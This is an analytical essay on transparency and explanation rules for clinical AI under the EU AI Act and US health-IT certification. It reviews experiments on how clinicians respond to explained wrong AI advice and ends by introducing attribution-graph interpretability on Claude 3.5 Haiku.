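Article 13 of the EU AI Act doesn't define what it means to "interpret" an output. It could mean knowing what the output implies about the patient. For example, a doctor who sees a sepsis score of 92 needs to know that this isn't a 92% chance of sepsis. Validation results and a clear manual are enough for this. It could also mean knowing why the system produced the output, which requires a causal account.

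The rest of the article fits the first meaning better. The provider must supply "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the data and the system's performance for particular groups of patients. Much of this overlaps with FDA's list. One item does require the provider to describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could argue that the item doesn't apply.

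Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, gives some support to the second meaning. It says deployers should be able to understand how a system works and what its strengths and limitations are. A general description of the method would probably meet that standard, and the recital doesn't mention explaining individual outputs.

Article 13 therefore doesn't require internal evidence, but such evidence could change what a provider has to disclose. Suppose the developer of the mammogram tool finds an internal feature that responds to one hospital's report template, and learns by intervening on the feature that it makes the tool recommend less urgent follow-up. The developer then knows of a circumstance that could endanger patients and must mention it in the instructions. The hospital would read a one-sentence warning about the template and wouldn't need to see the experiment.

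A developer might prefer not to look for such problems. The disclosure duty also covers foreseeable circumstances, so not knowing about a problem is a weaker excuse, but it would be hard to prove that anyone should have foreseen a problem visible only in the model's activations.

The requirement for correct instructions also matters for the language model that ranked home dialysis first because of a note about a long drive. Its instructions to hospitals would be incorrect if they described the guideline criteria on the screen as the basis for the ranking.

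### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the hospital to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice anomalies or unexpected performance
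- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available"
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it safely

Shapley bars like those on the sepsis screen would count as an interpretation tool, and an explanation based on sparse features presumably would too. The article mentions such tools only as an example and doesn't require any particular one.

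The scope of the duty could depend on whether "available" tools are only those that come with the product or any that exist. Under the first reading, a provider that supplies none has less to do. The second reading could expand the duty as research improves, and Article 8 gives it some support by tying compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Circuits and sparse features would be hard to describe that way for medical software today, but this could change before the duty takes effect.

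The provision on automation bias requires only that overseers can stay aware of it, so training and a warning might be enough to comply. Internal evidence adds little here. A convincing explanation could even worsen the bias by persuading a doctor to accept a bad recommendation, a risk researchers have tested in experiments with clinicians.

Internal evidence looks more useful for noticing anomalies. For example, a probe that detects likely errors could trigger a warning on the doctor's screen. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the probe flags 60 cases, including 40 of those 50. The model is wrong in two-thirds of the flagged cases and about 1% of the rest. A doctor who knows these two figures doesn't need to understand the probe to decide when to double-check.

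The overseer also doesn't have to be the treating doctor. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A large hospital could have a specialist team monitor the system and read more technical evidence than a doctor has time for, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

### What a notified body can examine

The provider must give the notified body technical documentation that describes the system's general logic and main design choices. The documentation must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs. A developer with results from probes or interventions could report them here in full, because the reader is a specialist with time to study them.

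Article 43, as amended by the European Union's omnibus, applies parts of the Act's Annex VII to medical devices. These let a notified body demand further evidence or tests. If all other reasonable means are insufficient, it can also get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters.

This is the Act's most direct way to get internal evidence, but it is a last resort. A notified body that doubted whether a model used kidney function would probably start by asking the developer to change the kidney results in some test records. It could justify examining the weights only if such tests couldn't resolve the doubt.

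Some notified bodies might lack the expertise to evaluate the weights. The omnibus created codes for the kinds of AI that a body is competent to assess, with separate codes for structured data, text, images and generative AI. A body that is good at checking a random forest therefore won't automatically qualify to check a language model.

A device maker that rents its model from a supplier may not have the weights. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the device maker needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. That gives European device makers more leverage than FDA's voluntary master file would, but it doesn't guarantee them access to activations. The supplier could argue, with good support in the current text, that compliance doesn't require such access.

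### Whether patients have a right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it doesn't cover most medical devices. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page limits the right to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Medical devices usually count as high-risk under Annex I instead, which is a list of product laws. If a doctor followed the mammogram tool's advice to wait a year before the next scan, the patient would have no claim under Article 86.

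Emergency triage is an exception because Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A triage program can be both a medical device and an Annex III system. When a system is both, the omnibus requires the provider to follow the assessment under device law.

If a hospital relied on such a program to put a patient at the back of the queue, the patient could ask for an explanation, but only if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects that the patient considered harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

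The hospital would have the duty to explain the program's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". It might say that the program ranked patients by urgency, that a nurse checked the ranking, and that the patient's normal pulse and oxygen level counted most. The claim about pulse and oxygen is causal, and the developer could check it using internal evidence. The hospital could rarely do this itself, and the patient would read only the hospital's short answer.

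The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. AlgoSoc counts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as such a law. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data.

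That is close to requiring a causal account. However, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which a company can find out by changing the inputs. The right also has little relevance to decision support, because a decision that a doctor has genuinely reviewed isn't fully automated.

### Postponed dates and the reform of device law

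As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For Annex III systems, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The omnibus attributes the delays to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it's unclear whether a triage patient could invoke Article 86 before then.

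A manufacturer can keep selling a device model without meeting the new duties if the first unit reaches the EU market before 2 August 2028 and the design doesn't change significantly. A company could therefore launch an opaque device in July 2028 and sell it for years. This would be easier with a fixed random forest than with a rented language model, because replacing the language model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some systems for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

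The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they apply. The omnibus requires it to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These can limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already provides equivalent or better protection. The MDR already requires instructions for use, so the Commission might decide that parts of Article 13 duplicate it. But the MDR has no obvious equivalent to Article 14's provision on interpretation tools.

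A separate reform of device law could have a larger effect. The Commission proposed it in December 2025 to reduce the burden on manufacturers, and it would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, a list of EU product laws in two sections (European Parliament, 2025). Products under the laws in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Very little of the Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section B, so the requirements have to come through the product's own law.

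The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) says this would make device rules the primary framework. Articles 13 and 14 would then no longer apply directly to medical devices.

The trade association MedTech Europe reports that during the omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into product laws, while the Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted both sets of rules to apply in parallel. The Council prevailed on medical devices, and only machinery moved to Section B.

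Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that moving medical devices would make safeguards depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of their timing or scope. The objection also applies to the current reform, though a firm deadline would partly address it. Lawmakers set one for machinery, requiring the Commission to write the Act's relevant requirements into machinery law and apply them by 2 August 2028.

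Parliament's health committee voted on the device reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but fewer checks would also weaken explanation requirements, because a device that no longer needs a notified body no longer meets the second condition for being high-risk. Articles 13 and 14 would then not apply to it, even if devices stayed in Section A.

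Parliament and the Council must agree on a text before the reform becomes law. Until then, manufacturers have to prepare for Articles 13 and 14 to apply in August 2028 without knowing whether device law will replace them first.

### Predictive tools in American health records

The US rule, 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), is part of a federal certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, so most use it. The rule dates from late 2023. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

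The rule applies to "predictive decision support interventions". Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training data". The output can be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A random forest that predicts sepsis fits the definition. The kidney-failure program doesn't, because its rules come from guidelines rather than training data.

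The definition doesn't depend on whether FDA regulates the tool, so a program could qualify for the device exemption and still need these disclosures. But Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that health-record software developers have to supply them only for tools that come as part of their certified products. The same doctors can therefore use a model their hospital built without receiving these disclosures.

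The developer must disclose 31 "source attributes", which together work as a model card, a standard summary of an AI model. The rule arranges them in nine groups:

| Group | Number of attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the output value means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users; whether the tool informs or replaces a decision |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Unsuitable tasks or patients, known risks and limitations |
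| Development and inputs | 4 | Who was in the training data; whether race, sex or date of birth is an input |
| Fairness process | 2 | How the developer tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where and by whom the tool was tested on outside data |
| Performance measures | 5 | Validity and fairness in original and outside data |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors the tool; results in local data |
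| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

None of the 31 attributes concerns the model's internal computation. Nearly all help a reader judge whether the tool works and for whom, so they are clinical grounds or close to it. The developer can mark some as unavailable, including those on external validation. A hospital would then at least know that the developer has no outside test results to offer.

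The attributes on inputs come closest to a causal account, but they only list the kinds of data the model receives. Suppose a model doesn't take race as an input but could infer it from the clinical notes it reads. The developer would correctly report on the card that race isn't an input. A probe might still find race in the activations, and an intervention could test whether that information affected the predictions. The developer could mention such a test when describing how it tried to reduce bias, but a comparison of error rates between racial groups would satisfy the rule just as well.

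The rule also requires developers to analyse the risks of each predictive tool, including risks to its "intelligibility", and to publish a summary. Internal evidence could help with that analysis, but developers could instead test whether clinicians understand the output.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the attributes must be in plain language and that users must be able to reach them "via direct display, drill down, or link out". The software has to give access to a limited set of identified users, so the main readers may be the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. A doctor who opened the attributes would see the same information for every patient, which could help them decide whether to trust the tool in general but not explain why it flagged a particular patient.

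### The proposal to remove the model card

ASTP/ONC, the federal health IT office that runs the certification programme, has since proposed a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, that would eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one for decision support. The office's page *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that the revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the proposal would also remove related risk-management requirements, which would presumably include the analysis of intelligibility.

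According to Reed Smith, the office's reasons for the removal are a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory approach to AI. But how often doctors use the card is a poor measure of its value to a hospital. Doctors may well ignore a card that is the same for every patient, while a hospital choosing between two sepsis tools might use it once and spare its doctors years of false alarms.

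In a comment letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares the model card to a nutrition label. The comparison also illustrates the model card's limits, since a nutrition label lists what is in a food but not how the factory made it.

The proposal was still pending in August 2026, according to The Regulatory Review, and no final rule is known to have followed. The change to the decision support criterion would take effect when a final rule does, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Until then, the 31 attributes remain in the regulations. If they are removed, hospitals that want the same information about an exempt program will have to negotiate for it in their contracts or rely on whatever the developer provides to meet Criterion 4.

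## Clinicians shown explanations of wrong AI advice

US and EU rules both rely partly on clinicians to catch a program's mistakes, on the assumption that clinicians do this better when they know more about the basis for a recommendation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested part of this assumption in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states.

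The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and another six with an AI model's predictions. Those predictions came from a standard model for three patients and from a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an image-based explanation with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

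Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The predictions changed that as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
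| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy to about 62% without explanations and about 64% with them. The researchers estimated that the explanations raised accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The explanations might therefore have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but the experiment shows that they didn't reverse all of it.

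### Experiments since 2023

Other studies of medical images have found that physicians often accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the AI's false diagnoses. Physicians made the most false diagnoses when they saw heat maps (saliency maps). The best format was a box around the suspicious area with a written report, but 32% of physicians' diagnoses were still false with this format. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

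Some results are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with ones that compared it to typical examples.

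With language models, the explanation is often text with citations. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied CORA, a program that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

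The citations had less welcome effects when CORA was wrong:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

This problem extends beyond explanations of a model's computation to citations, which offer clinical grounds for an answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. But the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, and those already persuaded by it may have rated them more generously. The bottom row also contains only 48 decisions.

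Wrong AI advice can still mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could all consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. But the results suggest that a provider who met the EU provision on automation bias with training and a warning would leave much of the bias in place.

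Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 experiment on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, which compared an AI prediction alone with predictions explained by similar images, a heat map, or a language model's account in plain words. Among 623 lay people, the language model's explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Among 153 primary care physicians, the experienced ones were more resistant to wrong advice. However, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians, too, deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a language model's explanation.

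One alternative to explaining wrong advice is to hide it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, again with cases of respiratory failure. For conditions the AI got wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the prediction, and 55% when a message that the model "defers to you" replaced it. But with that message, they left 42% of the conditions that needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition.

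This matters for the idea of using a probe to spot likely errors, because even a very accurate probe might lead clinicians to miss more treatments. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Few real probes would be that accurate. The increase in missed treatments was much smaller among clinicians who had used decision support before, although the study was too small to test that difference properly.

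How often any of this harms patients also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the wrong answer in 12 of those 120, which is 10% of the AI's errors but about 0.2% of all observations.

### A study with the UK regulator

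Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, asked regulators as well as clinicians what they wanted from explanations. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) convened these experts for four workshops. They examined three models that predicted heart attack risk from synthetic patient records: a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network.

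The neural network's predictions for individual patients came with explanations from LIME, which makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, records the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple model to the results. The output is a bar for each input, much like the Shapley bars on the sepsis screen.

The regulators were more interested in which inputs mattered to a model overall than in individual predictions. For individual predictions, they mainly wanted to know that clinicians could use the explanations safely. The clinicians wanted to know about the data and the medical considerations behind a model and cared less about its inner workings. They also found that the LIME charts took too long to read in a busy clinic, although the data scientists had thought them simple.

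One chart explained a false alarm in which the network was 97% confident that a low-risk patient was at high risk. The explanation listed an age over 75, an irregular heart rhythm, kidney disease and a past stroke. These are all sensible reasons to worry about a patient's heart, so the list would not have exposed the mistake.

The researchers then ran a pilot with eight other clinicians and ten synthetic patients, two of whom the network had misclassified. The clinicians diagnosed each patient before seeing the network's answer, its confidence and the explanation. As a group, they disagreed with the network on six patients and moved to its answer on five. Their accuracy improved overall, mostly because they corrected overestimates of risk for several low-risk patients. But they gave up a correct diagnosis of one high-risk patient. The network had rated that patient low risk because the record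 showed no angina, irregular rhythm or kidney disease.

All eight clinicians reported that the explanations made them more confident in their diagnoses. The regulators saw the switch to a wrong answer as a sign of automation bias or badly calibrated trust. No group saw the network's answers without explanations, so the pilot can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the answers. It also included only two wrong answers, too few to measure how well clinicians resist them.

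### How an explanation can leave an error hidden

A heat map shows where a model found something important, but not what it found there. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) gives the example of a chest X-ray that a model classified as pneumonia. The bright area on the map may include a cloudy patch of lung, which would be a good reason for the diagnosis. It may also include the edge of the heart or a texture that no radiologist would use. A doctor who sees the patch will naturally assume the model used it.

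A plausible heat map is a poor sign that the model is right. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two image models on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest and tested whether adding this measure to the model's confidence helped identify wrong findings. It never raised the AUROC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, 57% of one model's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered that to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it only to 50%.

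No doctors looked at the maps in that study, and a radiologist might notice something that a measure of concentration misses. But Chapagai and colleagues also point out that in some common networks, one type of heat map is just the model's score for a disease divided up over the image. Such a map can't provide an independent check on whether the score is right.

Clinicians sometimes accept wrong advice even when the explanation points to the error, as happened with the bone density maps. Those clinicians may not have realised what the highlighted area meant. Others may have had doubts but trusted the model anyway. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in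 which explanations that contained errors still made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw.

Evidence from inside the model could help with the first problem. If interventions showed that the pneumonia model had responded to the edge of the heart and not to the cloudy patch, a developer could tell the doctor so in a sentence, which would be more informative than a bright area covering both. Such evidence would help less in the case of the patient whom the UK clinicians wrongly reclassified. The network may have relied on the absence of angina, and a faithful account of that would still have sounded reassuring.

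Explaining a model's uncertainty might work better than explaining its answer. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using an AI that displayed an uncertainty score. They still agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations of the uncertainty then made them less confident in high-uncertainty wrong predictions. The paper reports no such improvement for low-uncertainty errors, which are the hardest for a doctor to catch.

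### Whether rules should require explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude that doctors can't rely on current explanation methods to decide whether to trust an individual output, and that thorough validation protects patients better. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors find faults in a model. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, add that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so an explanation may fit the output without giving the real reason for it. Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on evidence that a program is safe and effective.

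The best reply is that validation measures how software performs across groups of patients, while an accurate explanation can sometimes show that one patient is an exception, as in the earlier example of a biopsy entered in the wrong patient's chart. Validation also protects patients only if someone checks it, but exempt software reaches the US market without FDA review. The objection about imitation models is weaker against interventions, because they test the original model directly. However, interventions may reveal only part of the model's computation.

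London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that medicine has never required treatments to have a known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. As *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* summarises the argument, good clinical studies are what justify using a treatment or an AI tool. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats can precede sudden death. A large trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

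But an aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, while software can behave differently when the scanners, records or patients change. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their models to Stanford, it detected 14% of enlarged hearts, down from 41%. Knowing what a model relies on could help predict such failures. London could answer that the hospital should simply test the model on its own patients, which is probably the right first step. An account of the model's computation would be most useful for problems too rare to show up in a local test.

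In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that developers should build models people can follow directly, such as short scoring systems, rather than explain opaque ones. A simplified explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the explanation could replace the model. Rudin adds that for structured data, interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so.

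The UK study partly supports this. The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for the neural network. However, the random forest reached 0.96, and its many trees are also hard to follow. Structured data is also easier for simple models, which usually perform much worse on images and free text. Language models that are interpretable by construction are recent.

People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), lay people predicted apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Participants who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting its large errors than those who couldn't, possibly because they had more information to take in. Doctors might do better with a medical model, but that would need testing.

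Other arguments don't depend on catching errors. *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme et al., 2020) argues that omitting explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine, including patient autonomy. *Computer Knows Best?* (McDougall, 2019) gives the example of a program that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive. A patient who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects may get advice based on someone else's priorities.

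That patient mainly needs to know what the program is meant to achieve and what each treatment involves, and a developer can explain both without looking inside the model. This is harder with a language model, which may have no stated objective, so researchers might have to run experiments to find out what its recommendations favour. Some focus group participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* pointed out that clinical decisions made without AI aren't always fully explainable either, which is a fair argument against asking too much of software.

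Accountability is a stronger reason to want a causal account. If a recommendation injures a patient, investigators need to know whether the cause was the record, the program or the doctor's decision to follow it. Validation results can't establish that for a single case. But investigators could examine a stored copy of the model afterwards, with more time and expertise than the doctor had. A rule could therefore require developers to keep the records and model versions investigators would need, without requiring an explanation on the doctor's screen.

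The experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues' view that validation should come first. It is essential whatever the developer explains, and an explanation shouldn't count as protection against errors until it has been shown to work as one. The experiments don't show that every explanation would fail, and none tested sparse features or circuits.

### What a usability test of internal evidence would have to measure

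FDA suggests usability testing as one way to check whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation, but testing comprehension or preference wouldn't be enough. The clinicians who tested the sepsis screen read its bars almost perfectly, and those in the UK pilot felt more confident even though they had accepted a wrong answer. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together.

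Chanda and colleagues use two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues that come closer to what a regulator needs. Both start from the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's:

$$\text{acceptance of correct advice} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's correct answer}}{\text{cases where the clinician was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{resistance to wrong advice} = \frac{\text{correct answers kept}}{\text{cases where the clinician was right and the AI wrong}}$$

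In the CORA study, these were 110 of 171 (64.3%) and 31 of 48 (64.6%). Internal evidence would be useful if it raised the second figure without lowering the first. If it raised the second but also lowered the first, it might just be making clinicians more suspicious of all AI advice, which a warning label could do more simply.

Many clinicians will see the AI's answer before forming their own. To study this situation, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see the advice with or without the internal evidence, and compare how often each group rejects wrong and correct advice. A third group could see a fake explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes making fake explanations by shuffling the contributions so that they belong to the wrong inputs. If the fake explanations changed decisions as much as the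 real ones, any benefit would not be coming from the content of the evidence.

The rates at which clinicians reject wrong and correct advice both matter because correct advice is usually far more common. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Without internal evidence, clinicians reject 20 of the wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 correct ones. With it, they reject 30 wrong ones and 114 correct ones. They catch ten more errors but also reject 19 more correct recommendations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

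It would also be easier to show that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice than to show that they don't lead clinicians to reject more correct advice. Researchers would need nearly 100 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the rejection rate from 40% to 60%. If clinicians normally reject 10% of correct advice, researchers would need about 2,800 decisions about correct advice in each group to rule out an increase of more than two percentage points, and more if the same clinicians made many of those decisions.

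## Tracing a diagnosis inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

A usability test of internal evidence would need some evidence to show the clinicians. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what it could look like for a medical question. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

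The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were mildly raised. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure.

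The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model might have worked out the diagnosis internally and then picked a question that fits it, or it might have learned that texts listing these findings tend to mention eyesight next. Its answer would be the same either way, so the researchers used an attribution graph to find out which had happened.

### How the researchers build a graph

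A language model like Haiku has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between the positions of different words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position.

As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, the first step is to train a more readable stand-in for the MLP layers, called a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), it uses a few active features at a time, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. In the version for Haiku, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

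$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the list of activations that layer $\ell$ receives, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for an average token.

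The stand-in is imperfect. In a smaller test model, the best transcoder reproduced the most likely next token for only half of a set of prompts that excluded those the model found easy. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back what the transcoder missed, as "error nodes". They also hold the attention patterns, which determine where the model draws information from, at their values from the original run. The patched version then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt, though it may reach it by different steps.

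With all that fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The strength of the source feature is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to the target on this prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of the edges into it. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt, the errors and the candidate next tokens.

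A made-up graph for the pregnant patient might look like this:

| From | To | Strength × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | Preeclampsia | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | Preeclampsia | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | Preeclampsia | 2 × 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Error node | Preeclampsia | | 0.5 |
| Abdominal pain | Gallbladder disease | 3 × 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | Gallbladder disease | 2 × 0.4 | 0.8 |
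| Preeclampsia | "visual" | 4 × 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Headache | "visual" | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error node | "visual" | | 0.3 |
| Gallbladder disease | "appetite" | 2 × 0.7 | 1.4 |

The four edges into the preeclampsia feature add up to 4.0, which becomes the feature's strength. "Visual" scores 3.0 and "appetite" scores 1.4, so the model outputs a question about vision.

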